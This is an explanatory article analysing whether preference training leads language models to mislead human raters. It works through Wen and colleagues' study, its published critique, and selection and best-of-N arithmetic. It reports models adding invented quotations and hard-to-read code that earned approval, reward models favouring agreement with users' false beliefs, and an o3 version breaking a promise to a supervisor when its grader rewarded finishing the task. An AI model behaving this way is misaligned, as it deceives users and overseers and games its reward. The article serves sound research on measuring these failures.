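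The abstract of Wen and colleagues' paper gives the increase in the false positive rate as 24.1% for question answering and 18.3% for programming. These figures are percentage points, since the results section shows the rate rising from 41.0% to 65.1% for question answering and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programming. The relative increases are 59% and 62%, so programming has the larger relative increase even though its increase in points is smaller. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique of the study published in ICLR Blogposts, argues that faults in the training setup probably inflated both increases.

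Relative figures are especially hard to interpret without the starting level. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had language models judge whether programs passed particular tests. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the program itself as when an unrelated model had. This is strong evidence of bias, but a 20-fold ratio could mean a rise from 0.1% to 2% or from 4% to 80%. Overall, 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct.

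Percentage-point changes can also mislead when they are shares of different totals. In the running example, correctness rises by 10 points and the false positive rate by 15, but the 10 points are a share of all answers and the 15 are a share of wrong answers only, so comparing them doesn't show that the harm exceeds the benefit. The comparable figures are the 14-point rise in correct-approved answers and the 3-point rise in undetected errors, both shares of all answers.

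### What a study should report

The table gives each figure for both sets of invented numbers, before and after training.

| Figure | Question it answers | Running example | Flat-approval example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate (A) | How often do raters accept an answer? | 55% → 72% | 60% → 60% |
| Excess approval (A − p) | How far do raters overstate accuracy? | 5 → 12 points | 0 → 10 points |
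| Evaluation error rate (E) | How often do raters disagree with the key? | 25% → 24% | 24% → 20% |
| False positive rate (f) | How often do raters approve a wrong answer? | 30% → 45% | 30% → 30% |
| Share of approved answers that are wrong (b / A) | How likely is an approved answer to be wrong? | 27.3% → 25% | 20% → 25% |
| Undetected errors per question (b) | How often does a question end in an undetected error? | 15% → 18% | 12% → 15% |

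The four shares, a, b, c and d, reported for both the before and after models, are the smallest set of figures that answers all of these questions. Readers can calculate every row of the table from them, but cannot recover the four shares from any single row. *STARD 2015*, a reporting guideline for medical studies of diagnostic tests by Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), similarly calls for a cross-tabulation of the test's results against the reference standard. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a review that cites the guideline, explains that any single measure can depend on the mix of cases as well as on the test. Many of the studies it examined did not give enough figures for the reviewers to reconstruct the cross-tabulation.

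Fiedler recommends publishing a judge's error rates separately for each model, with confidence intervals. Studies of preference training can make this possible by reporting the four shares as counts. An undetected-error share of 18% is far less certain when it comes from 18 of 100 answers than from 1,800 of 10,000.

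## A worked case: the 2024 study of question answering and programming

The study by Wen and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, is the main published one to measure correctness, approval and raters' errors before and after preference training. Approval rose in all three of its experiments, while correctness barely changed. Under the recovery formulas, undetected errors account for almost all of the rise, and in one experiment for more than all of it. However, a later critique found that in the two question-answering experiments, the model's input usually lacked the text needed to answer correctly. That left the model little room to improve except by sounding more convincing.

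### Tasks, models and rewards

The question-answering experiments used QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers kept two of the four possible answers to each question, the correct one and the wrong one with the most votes. The model had to choose one and argue for it. The answer key came from three to five people who worked without a time limit.

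For programming, the researchers used APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems. The model wrote a Python program for each problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed every unit test for that problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and each test ran the program on one input and checked the output.

The before models were small, with about seven billion parameters each. One was a version of Llama 2 that had learned to imitate 531 example answers with arguments. The other was a version of DeepSeek-Coder that had learned to imitate correct programs. The researchers then trained them further with reinforcement learning, using three different rewards:

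- For question answering, a "task-specific" reward model imitated people's verdicts on answers and arguments about QuALITY passages.
- In a second question-answering experiment, a "general" reward model imitated the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models.
- For programming, there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so the researchers wrote a rule that imitated raters' habits.

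The programming rule came from a pilot study in which raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem. The rule's verdicts correlated with the raters' at 0.59, nearly as well as one rater's correlated with another's (0.63). True correctness correlated with the raters' verdicts at only 0.49. A model could thus earn the reward with a program that would satisfy most raters but fail the full test suite.

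### Raters, judgements and the choice of questions

Wen and colleagues hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork to judge answers about the passages, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering to judge programs. They had started with 45 and 20 but dropped those who did badly or carelessly on ten practice items, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued. The remaining raters were probably more careful than the average person who clicks a thumbs-up button.

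Raters had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, which they could read, and ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own test inputs. They didn't know which model had written each answer or program.

Raters gave their confidence that the answer was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The researchers counted 75% and 100% as approval and everything else, including 50% ("unsure"), as rejection. If a rater was unsure about a wrong answer before training but is fairly confident in a more polished wrong answer afterward, the study records a new undetected error, even though the rater had not spotted the mistake before either.

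The payments discouraged raters from answering "unsure". For programs, a verdict at full confidence earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, a verdict at 75% confidence earned $4 if correct and $2 if wrong, and "unsure" earned $2. A rater with no idea whether a program worked could therefore expect $5 from claiming full confidence, $3 from claiming 75% confidence and $2 from answering "unsure". The researchers did this on purpose and warn against reading the confidence levels as real probabilities.

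Each experiment used 250 questions. The researchers took 200 from the questions where the before and after models were both right or both wrong, with a balance of the two, and 50 from the questions where only one model was right. They then reweighted the judgements to match the full set of questions. If only one model was right on 40% of all questions, for example, those 50 would have to represent 40% of the total, so each would count almost three times as much as one of the other 200. The false positive rate covers only questions that both models answered wrongly.

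### What changed after training

| | Question answering, task-specific reward | Question answering, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluation error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, both-wrong questions | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The error rates for question answering were high from the start. Raters were wrong about 41–43% of the time before training, while random guessing between the two options would be wrong 50% of the time. After training with the task-specific reward, they were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Few people can read a 5,000-token passage in three minutes, so the raters probably relied heavily on the model's argument and whatever it quoted.

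The study describes only one question-answering model from before preference training, yet its error rate is 42.9% in one experiment and 40.8% in the other. This 2.1-point gap presumably comes from different questions and judgements, and gives a rough idea of the noise. It is small compared with a rise of 15.6 points, but less so compared with a rise of 7.4 points.

The false positive rates are based on fewer questions than the other figures. If the "balance" among the 200 questions means equal halves, about 100 were both-wrong. Assuming one independent judgement of each answer, the rises in the table would be between 2.7 and 3.5 times their standard errors. This new calculation is somewhat optimistic because each rater judged many answers, but chance alone is unlikely to explain all three rises.

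A few unusually gullible raters don't explain the results either. Wen and colleagues compared each rater's error rate on the two models and found that it rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming. Paired t-tests of the average rise gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The programming p-value is only just below the usual 0.05 threshold, despite a rise of 14.4 points, because there were only ten raters. These tests account for variation between raters, but not for how much the results would vary if the researchers trained the same model again from the start.

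The raters put at least as much effort into checking the model's work after preference training as before. In question answering, they used the full three minutes for both models. In programming, they spent slightly longer on the preference-trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

The wrong answers changed after preference training. One question asked what redirecting funds to open-access journals would do. Both before and after training, the model wrongly answered that publishers' funds would increase. Before training, it gave a loose argument about lower costs. After training, it supported the answer with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the rater mentioned the statistics as a reason for agreeing.

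Before preference training, the model's incorrect programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote. After training, its incorrect programs could pass all three to five of a rater's tests. They also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters had to rely on tests rather than reading the code. In one pair of programs, the one written before training passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its mistake was easy to see in a short, clearly named function. The one written after training passed only 26.8%, but the rater accepted it as correct.

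### Training on true correctness

Wen and colleagues also ran a control to test whether the imperfect rewards were the cause. They repeated the reinforcement learning but rewarded the model only when its answer matched the answer key, then had people judge its answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards.

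In question answering, the reward did not depend on the model's explanations, which stayed unconvincing, and raters often chose "unsure". Because "unsure" counts as rejection, some of the new correct answers would have fallen into the correct-rejected share, and raters hardly noticed the improvement. The unconvincing explanations may also partly account for the smaller rise in false positives, since raters are unlikely to approve a wrong answer when the argument for it is unconvincing.

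The control shows that the researchers' training procedure could raise correctness when they rewarded it. A simple failure of the reinforcement learning code is therefore unlikely to explain why correctness stayed flat in the main experiments, though the control doesn't rule out problems with the information used by the rewards in those experiments.

### Splitting the three rises in approval

The results that follow are new calculations from the published totals, using the earlier formula for the change in undetected errors:

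Δb = (ΔE + ΔA − Δp) / 2

For question answering with the task-specific reward, the evaluation error rate rose by 15.6 points and approval rose by 6.0. If correctness did not change, undetected errors rose by (15.6 + 6.0) / 2 = 10.8 points. This exceeds the rise in approval, so the share of answers that were both correct and approved must have fallen by 4.8 points. Under the same assumption, undetected errors rose by 8.4 points with the general reward, and correct, approved answers rose by 1.0; in programming, undetected errors rose by 14.4 points, and correct, approved answers barely changed.

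Correctness probably did change a little. For the general reward, Wen and colleagues report a change of −1.8 points, which raises the estimate for undetected errors from 8.4 to 9.3 points and leaves only 0.1 points for correct-approved answers. For the other two experiments, they report only that correctness barely increased. The next table gives the split for a range of possible changes in correctness. In each cell, the first figure is the change in undetected errors and the second is the change in correct-approved answers, both in percentage points of all answers.

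| If correctness changed by | Task-specific reward | General reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 points | +11.8 / −5.8 | +9.4 / 0.0 | +15.4 / −1.1 |
| 0 points | +10.8 / −4.8 | +8.4 / +1.0 | +14.4 / −0.1 |
| +2 points | +9.8 / −3.8 | +7.4 / +2.0 | +13.4 / +0.9 |
| +5 points | +8.3 / −2.3 | +5.9 / +3.5 | +11.9 / +2.4 |

Each extra point of correctness moves only half a point from undetected errors to correct answers that raters approve, because the formula halves Δp. The other half point goes to correct answers that raters reject.

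The formula also implies that undetected errors make up more than half of a rise in approval whenever the evaluation error rate rises by more than correctness does. Their share would have fallen to half only if correctness had risen by 15.6 points with the task-specific reward, 7.4 with the general reward and 14.4 in programming. Nobody would call gains that large "barely" an increase, so the main conclusion holds under any plausible reading of the correctness figures.

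Estimating how the raters' two rates changed requires knowing the level of correctness as well as how much it changed. The later critique puts correctness in the original general-reward experiment at about 52% before training and 50% after. In programming, it found 35% correctness for the model before training, which it describes as similar to the original. If we use those levels and assume that correctness stayed constant in the other two experiments, the recovered shares imply the following:

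| | Correctness used | Change in true approval rate (t) | Change in false positive rate (f), all wrong answers | Reported change, both-wrong questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific reward | 52% → 52% | about −9 points | about +22 points | +24.1 points |
| General reward | 52% → 50.2% | +1 to +4 points | +16 to +19 points | +23.5 points |
| Programming | 35% → 35% | about 0 | about +22 points | +18.3 points |

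The general-reward row gives ranges because the starting values of a and b affect the results when correctness changes, and the published changes are not enough to determine them. The two columns for the false positive rate use overlapping judgements, so neither independently confirms the other, but their rough agreement shows that the large reported rises are not limited to the both-wrong questions. In all three experiments raters became much more willing to approve wrong answers. More surprisingly, the t column shows that their willingness to approve correct answers hardly rose, and fell with the task-specific reward.

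### What the model and the reward could see

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll wrote the critique of this study in ICLR Blogposts. They had planned to build on the work, and began by rerunning its code for question answering with the general reward. As in the study, reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained model gave the same letter for about 98% of questions, "A" in some runs and "B" in others. Even before this training, the model that came with the original code answered "B" 88.5% of the time.

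Looking for the cause, the critics found that the code cut every passage off after 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Llama 2 can read at most 4,096 tokens, so some shortening was unavoidable, but not nearly this much. The critics gave GPT-4o the questions with both the full and shortened passages, and it classified 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to answer the question. That figure depends on GPT-4o's accuracy, but even with a large error, most questions would be unanswerable from the shortened text.

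The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but no part of the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether the passage supported it. The paper doesn't mention the shortening or explain that the reward model worked without the passage. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the language model's inputs, so a reader would have had little reason to notice.

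These faults also make the reweighted totals harder to trust. With two options, the before and after models differ in correctness exactly when they choose different letters. If the before model answered "B" 88.5% of the time and the after model answered "A" 98% of the time, they would differ on about 87% of questions. The 50 questions sampled from that group would then carry about 87% of the weight in correctness, approval and evaluation error. If the after model had answered "B" 98% of the time instead, the same 50 questions would carry only about 13%. These are new calculations from the critics' reruns and the released before model, and the after models that the raters saw may have behaved differently. But in the first case, a 9.4-point rise in approval would depend mostly on 50 questions, and the split between correct and wrong answers would be just as uncertain.

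Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then repaired the setup. They gave the full passage to both the language model and the reward model, which required switching to Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read much longer texts. They also changed the instructions so that the model reasoned before choosing an answer instead of choosing first and justifying it afterwards. Reward and accuracy both rose during training, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%. In the original setup, accuracy had gone from about 52% to 50%.

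The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault. The experiment's code limited both problem descriptions and programs to 384 tokens, which truncated about 30–35% of the descriptions. The critics suggest that the limit on programs may have encouraged dense code that raters found hard to read. They would still be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect in programming. Since the model could read the complete problem about two thirds of the time, the programming result is better evidence than the other two, although it comes from only ten raters.

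### How far the critique goes

The critics tested only one of the three setups, and they had nobody judge the new answers. They therefore know that accuracy rose after the repairs, but not what happened to approval or the false positive rate. They argue that a model must learn to exploit its reward model before it can mislead people in the same way, and that after the repairs the model no longer learned to exploit it. Their evidence for the second claim is that reward and accuracy rose together, but the remaining wrong answers could still have been more convincing than before.

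The critics also changed several things at once. To separate the effects, they kept the new model, Llama 3.1, and the new instructions but went back to the short passages and the reward model without a passage. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, so access to the passage accounts for most of the gain. However, the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the new model or the new instructions had already removed it. The critics did not test the two separately; their budget was tight, and a single run took eight high-end processors about three days. Their summary attributes the original pattern entirely to the missing text, which goes further than this result allows. A combination of the missing text and the older model or instructions would fit the evidence better.

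In the control experiment, which rewarded true correctness, correctness rose, presumably with the same short passages, since the paper mentions no other change. The critique does not discuss how this happened, but the model may have used the minority of passages that contained the answer, or clues in the wording of the options. Either way, some improvement was possible with the short passages, so the lack of improvement under the blind reward was probably due in large part to the reward itself.

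The study's researchers replied in a forum version of the critique, from December 2025. They describe the study as a "model organism", a system built with a known flaw so that researchers can study its effects. They say that the flaws in the rewards were part of the design, but that they never instructed or trained the model to deceive people, so the deception was still unintended. They add that popular reinforcement learning software commonly shortens long texts, although the largest companies may be able to avoid this. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long document, as earlier studies of debate between models had done.

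The last point is only partly convincing. The critics note that judges in the earlier work had other help, such as a quotation checker that would have exposed invented quotations. The raters in the 2024 study also had the passage on screen for three minutes, so the reward model had less information than the people it was supposed to imitate. And raters' limited time does not justify hiding the passage from the model that has to answer the question. The reply is stronger on truncation, since a smaller developer could easily make the same mistake without noticing.

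### Why the setup favours false positives

Whether the deception counts as "unintended" makes no difference to the arithmetic. What matters is that a model which cannot see the evidence can hardly gain correctness. If correctness stays fixed, the change in approval reduces to

ΔA = pΔt + (1 − p)Δf

so approval can rise only if raters approve more of the correct answers, more of the wrong ones, or both. A model that is guessing cannot reserve its most convincing arguments for the correct answers, because it does not know which they are. In the question-answering experiments, where about half the answers were wrong, an equal rise in t and f would have put about half of any gain in approval into undetected errors. Training with the passage in view could have put some of that gain into new correct answers instead.

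This explains why correctness contributed nothing, but not why undetected errors rose so much. With the general reward, an equal rise in both rates would have added about 4.7 points of undetected errors, but the recovered figure is 9.3. With the task-specific reward, it would have added about 3 points, but the recovered figure is 10.8 if correctness did not change. The excess could come from the few heavily weighted questions, or training may have changed the arguments in a way that helped wrong answers more than correct ones. The published totals are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

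In the critics' repaired experiment, wrong answers fell from 51 to 28 in every 100. If raters had approved 46.7% of the wrong answers before training, the rate on both-wrong questions in the original experiment with the general reward, they would have had to approve more than 85% of the wrong answers after training for undetected errors per question to increase. A rise to only 70% would still have meant that wrong answers had become much harder to catch, but undetected errors would have fallen from about 24 to about 20 in every 100 answers.

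## Why accuracy and false positives can rise together

After preference training, a model can answer more questions correctly while raters approve a larger share of its wrong answers. This can happen even if the raters judge as they did before and the model writes no new kind of answer. Training makes approved answers more common and rejected ones rarer. If raters approve correct answers more often than wrong ones, accuracy rises. The wrong answers that raters catch also become rarer, so the ones they miss make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

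### Making approved answers more common

The simplest account of preference training treats it as selection among answers the model could already give. Raters would approve some of these answers and reject the rest. Training makes each approved answer K times as likely relative to each rejected one, without changing the wording of any answer or the raters' verdict on it.

With the before-values of the running example and K = 3, the first step multiplies the two approved shares by 3. The four numbers then add up to 210, so the second step divides each by 210 to turn them back into shares.

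| | Before | After multiplying | After dividing by 210 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: correct-approved | 40% | 120 | 57.1% |
| b: wrong-approved | 15% | 45 | 21.4% |
| c: correct-rejected | 10% | 10 | 4.8% |
| d: wrong-rejected | 35% | 35 | 16.7% |

Correctness rises from 50% to 62%, and the false positive rate rises from 30% to 56%. The share of approved answers that are wrong, b / A, stays at 27.3% because K multiplies the numbers of correct and wrong approved answers by the same factor.

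Correctness does not always rise. Before training, 72.7% of approved answers are correct (40 of 55), compared with 22.2% of rejected ones (10 of 45). Overall correctness is the average of these two figures, weighted by how many answers raters approve and reject. Selection raises the approval rate from 55% to 78.6% and so gives more weight to the higher figure. The condition for accuracy to rise is therefore

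a / A > c / (1 − A)

Approved answers must be correct more often than rejected ones. This is equivalent to t > f, meaning that raters approve correct answers more often than wrong ones. Even poor raters usually do this.

The false positive rate can rise without this condition. Its odds, b / d, become K times larger, so it rises whenever raters approve some but not all wrong answers. In the limit, selection would leave only approved answers, so accuracy would level off at 72.7% and the false positive rate would reach 100%.

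The running example ends at 72% approval, which selection alone would reach with K at about 2.1. Correctness would then be 58.6% and the false positive rate 47.4%. The actual after-values are 60% and 45%, so the 15-point rise in false positives, which looked alarming by itself, is slightly smaller than selection would produce. Nothing in those numbers requires less careful raters or a more persuasive model. (These are new calculations from invented numbers, as are the other calculations from the running example in this section.)

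### The covariance theorem

A real reward is usually a score on a continuous scale. Shapira and colleagues prove a result that covers any reward. They assume that training maximises the average reward minus the usual penalty for drifting from the before model. This penalty is 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. A larger β weakens the penalty, so training pushes harder towards high rewards.

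For each question, the best possible solution multiplies the before model's probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward, and divides by Z so that the new probabilities sum to one. Z is the average of e^(βr) over the before model's answers. If approval earns a reward of 1 and rejection earns 0, e^β is the factor K from the selection model, and Z is 2.1 in the example above.

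Now let g be any bounded measurement of an answer. It could be 1 if the answer has some feature and 0 if it doesn't, in which case the average of g is how often the feature occurs. The theorem is

(average g after training) − (average g before training) = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

Cov is the covariance of g and e^(βr) over the before model's answers, which is the average of g × e^(βr) minus the product of their separate averages. It is positive when answers with the feature tend to carry more weight than answers without it.

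This follows because training multiplies each probability by e^(βr) / Z, so the new average of g is the average of g × e^(βr) under the old probabilities, divided by Z. Subtracting the old average of g and putting everything over Z leaves the covariance of g and e^(βr) in the numerator.

To apply the theorem to undetected errors, let g be 1 for an answer that is wrong and approved, and 0 otherwise. The average of g × e^(βr) is 0.15 × 3 = 0.45, and the product of the separate averages of g and e^(βr) is 0.15 × 2.1 = 0.315. The covariance is the difference, 0.135. Dividing it by 2.1 gives a rise of 6.4 points, from 15% to 21.4%, as in the table. If g is 1 for a correct answer instead, the covariance is 0.25 and the rise is 11.9 points. Both covariances are positive, so accuracy and undetected errors rise together.

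The theorem also shows how the result can depend on the amount of training. When β is small, the change in g is approximately β times the covariance of g with the reward, so average rewards determine its direction. When β is large, a few very high rewards can outweigh all the others. Shapira and colleagues construct an example in which the direction reverses for this reason. In a version with invented numbers, half of a model's answers are correct and score 1. Of the wrong answers, 99% score 0 and 1% score 10. At β = 0.1, training raises correctness to 52%. At β = 1, the wrong answers that score 10 become most of the model's output, and correctness falls to about 1%.

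The result describes ideal training. It assumes that the optimisation finds the exact maximum, which real algorithms only approximate.

### How often a reward favours a false belief

Shapira and colleagues also measured how often public reward models prefer a wrong answer to a correct one. They used factual questions in which the user either suggests a mistaken answer or challenges the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated and scored 64 answers that endorsed the user's view and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This proportion was slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer, and similar for three reward models that ranged from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

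On those prompts, the condition for accuracy to rise probably doesn't hold, and preference training would teach the model to be wrong more often. On the other 60–70%, it would teach the model to correct the user.

The percentage is uncertain. The researchers produced the two sets of answers with different instructions, one telling the model to support the user and the other telling it to put accuracy first. They did not control for length or tone, and they acknowledge that the reward models may have preferred the encouraging style of the endorsing answers. In one of their listed prompt templates, the user suggests the correct answer, so some prompts may not have contained a false belief.

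The direction of the effect has better support. The researchers grouped prompts by whether the reward favoured agreeing with the user. For each prompt, they took several answers from a different language model and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers increased, agreement became more common on prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the others, as the theorem predicts. The same reward model defined the groups and picked the answers, but the answers were new.

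### Choosing the best of N answers

That procedure is called best-of-N sampling: the before model writes N answers to a question, and the one with the highest reward is used. It involves no training, so it can only select from what the before model already writes. Shapira and colleagues give a matching theorem for it:

(average g of chosen answers) − (average g before) = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

U is the share of answers from the model before preference training that score no higher than a given answer. That answer is selected only if none of the other N − 1 answers scores higher, which has probability U^(N−1). Since it could be any of the N answers, selection multiplies its probability by N × U^(N−1), which is at most N. With N = 4, an answer in the middle of the ranking becomes half as likely as before (4 × 0.5³), and the highest-scoring answers become about four times as likely.

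The proof assumes that two answers never have the same reward, so the formula does not apply to yes-or-no approval, where ties are constant. That case is easy to work out directly. Suppose N = 2 and the choice is random when both answers get the same verdict. Raters in the running example reject both with probability 0.45², so approval rises to 79.75%. Correctness becomes 62.5%, the false positive rate 58%, and the share of approved answers that are wrong is still 27.3%. Picking the better of two answers therefore has almost the same effect as training with K = 3. (The formula with ties ignored would give 22.4% undetected errors instead of the correct 21.75%.)

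Research on repeated sampling with imperfect checkers reaches the same limit. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of ending up with a correct answer when a system draws N answers and submits one that the checker accepts. In the notation used here it is

(a / A) × (1 − (1 − A)^N)

The first part is the share of accepted answers that are correct, which does not change with more sampling. The part in the second brackets is the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer, which approaches 1 as N grows. In the running example, five samples give a 71.4% chance of success, and more samples cannot raise it above 72.7%.

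Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) concluded in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that no amount of retrying will let a weak model catch up with a strong one at programming if the weak model's programs that pass the tests are less likely to be correct than the strong model's untested first attempts.

A better checker can raise the limit, but repeating the same checks may not help. Iyengar compared one verdict from a randomly chosen language-model judge with the majority of nine verdicts chosen the same way. On a set of difficult science questions, the majority raised the success rate by 4.8 points when the system had 64 answers to choose from. On mathematics problems it made almost no difference, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

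### Selection and learned persuasion

Preference training can act through selection, where the model gives the same answers as before training but in different proportions. It can also lead to learned persuasion, where the model writes a new kind of wrong answer that raters accept more often, for example by adding invented evidence.

The false positive rate can rise just as much when the model learns to make its wrong answers more convincing. Suppose correctness in the running example stays at 50% and raters still approve 80% of correct answers, but they now approve 56% of wrong ones, the same false positive rate as under selection with K = 3. Undetected errors rise from 15% to 28% of all answers, while approval rises only to 68%. The share of approved answers that are wrong rises from 27.3% to 41%, so people who rely on approved answers are much worse off. Under selection, that share did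 not change.

The false positive rate can also rise because a model has become more capable. Iyengar examined 17 models on short programming problems, using the original tests as the checker and a much larger set as the answer key. The share of wrong programs that passed the original tests rose with accuracy, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. The tests were the same for every model, so more lenient tests cannot explain the rise. It probably happened because better models make fewer obvious mistakes, and the mistakes they still make are harder to detect.

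Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models produce more false positives on the same kind of problem. This and Iyengar's seemingly opposite result can both hold, because Stroebl and colleagues measure b / A, while Iyengar measures f. A stronger model can easily have a higher f and a lower b / A because it writes far fewer wrong programs.

The line between selection and persuasion is slightly blurred. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so a "new" kind of answer is one that was too rare to notice before. With a continuous reward and enough training, selection can make such an answer common, as it did with the wrong answers that scored 10 in the earlier example. Someone with access to the training run could try to measure the difference directly. *PRICE-RL*, a training algorithm for designing biological sequences, splits each update into a part that reweights sequences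 the model already produces and a part that moves the model towards new ones. The split comes from the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolutionary change.

### How to tell them apart

Researchers who have only the answers and the raters' verdicts can start with the share of approved answers that are wrong. Selection on yes-or-no approval keeps this share constant, so a clear rise points to persuasion or to a reward that favours wrong approved answers over correct ones. Researchers should compare within one type of question at a time, because a change in the mix of question types among approved answers can also shift the overall share. Stroebl and colleagues note, for example, that programming problems that need more attempts tend to be harder and more prone to false positives.

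A constant or falling share does not rule out persuasion. If the model also learns to answer more questions correctly, the new correct answers lower the share and can hide an increase in convincing errors. In the running example, the share falls from 27.3% to 25%, which could result from some learning alone or from a lot of learning combined with some persuasion.

Selection on raters' approval should raise the true approval rate along with the false positive rate, since K multiplies the odds of approval equally for correct and wrong answers. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the estimated true approval rate barely rose or fell while the false positive rate rose by about 20 points, so such selection cannot be the whole explanation there.

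Best-of-N sampling from the before model gives a more direct comparison. Researchers can draw N answers to each question, keep the one that the training reward scores highest, and have raters judge it without knowing its source. They should choose N so that raters approve of these answers as often as they approve of the after model's. If the after model's answers then contain more undetected errors than the selected ones, training has an effect beyond that of selection at that strength.

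In the running example, selecting the best of 2 answers on about 69% of the questions and using a single answer on the rest would give 72% approval and 19.6% undetected errors. The model after preference training has 18% undetected errors, so there is no sign of persuasion. In the persuasion scenario, the model after training has 68% approval and 28% undetected errors, while selection would give 18.5% undetected errors at the same approval. Selection cannot account for the extra 9.5 points.

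New raters must judge the chosen answers, because the verdicts used to choose them would overstate how often other people approve. A rater sometimes approves an answer by chance, and choosing approved answers also selects for those chance approvals.

Best-of-N can also help test whether selection alone explains a rise in a particular kind of error. If one in 1,000 answers from the model before preference training contains invented statistics, best-of-2 can raise that rate to at most two in 1,000. If the model after training invents statistics in one answer out of ten, best-of-2 selection cannot explain the increase.

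### Models that respond to what the grader wants

The selection model doesn't explain why a language model writes what it writes. The language model may have picked up habits that happened to earn approval, or it may have learned to work out what its grader wants and supply it. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) separates reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward by unintended means, from reward-seeking, where it reasons about what would be rewarded and acts on that. A program that learned to spin a boat in circles for points was reward hacking without any concept of reward. Conversely, a model that avoids cheating on a test only because it expects a grader to notice is reward-seeking without reward hacking.

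*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) introduces a test for reward-seeking that trains two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents describe an automated grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style its grader prefers, the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. The documents give users a different preference from the grader's because a model that aims only to help users might otherwise assume that they share the grader's taste.

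The researchers applied this to four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions more strongly favored the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and the law. The results changed much less when the documents set those other authorities against each other, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to documents in general. The trend was clear on some tests and weak or mixed on others.

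The result for honesty was more striking. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish the task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. With those two preferences swapped, it broke the promise 9% of the time. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

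The method may be somewhat biased towards finding reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues tested it on three models they had trained to please a known authority. It usually identified the right authority, but the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly on three of four tests. The researchers think its training had not fully worked. Comparing stages of the same run is less vulnerable to a constant bias of this kind.

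It is also unclear how general the trend is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect.

These experiments used automated graders and did not measure how often people approved wrong answers, so the results do not give a false positive rate for human raters. They do suggest caution in using such a rate. A model that has only acquired habits should make much the same kinds of error whoever is judging, but a reward-seeking model could change its errors to suit the grader it expects. A rate measured with one group of raters might then be a poor guide to how many errors another group would miss.

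## More lenient raters or less discerning ones

The false positive rate can rise because raters become more lenient and approve more answers of every kind, or because they become less discerning and get worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. A developer can make lenient raters stricter by changing their instructions or pay, but raters who cannot tell the difference need more time, better tools or answers that are easier to check. In the running example, raters approve 45% of wrong answers after training, up from 30%, and 90% of correct ones, up from 80%. Since both rates rose, the raters look more lenient. It is harder to say whether they also became less discerning, because the usual measures of discernment give conflicting results.

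### Signal detection theory

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate leniency from discernment. *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* gives an example in which a person in a dark room presses a button on seeing a faint light. When the experimenter introduces a large penalty for every missed light, the person presses more often. They catch more lights and also report more that were never there, but their ability to tell a faint light from darkness has not changed.

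To apply the theory to raters, suppose that they judge how convincing each answer seems on a single scale. Correct answers tend to seem more convincing, but some wrong answers seem more convincing than some correct ones, so the two groups form overlapping bell curves. Raters approve every answer above a threshold. The true approval rate, t, is the share of the correct-answer curve above the threshold, and the false positive rate, f, is the share of the wrong-answer curve above it. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, while moving the curves closer together makes the rates more alike.

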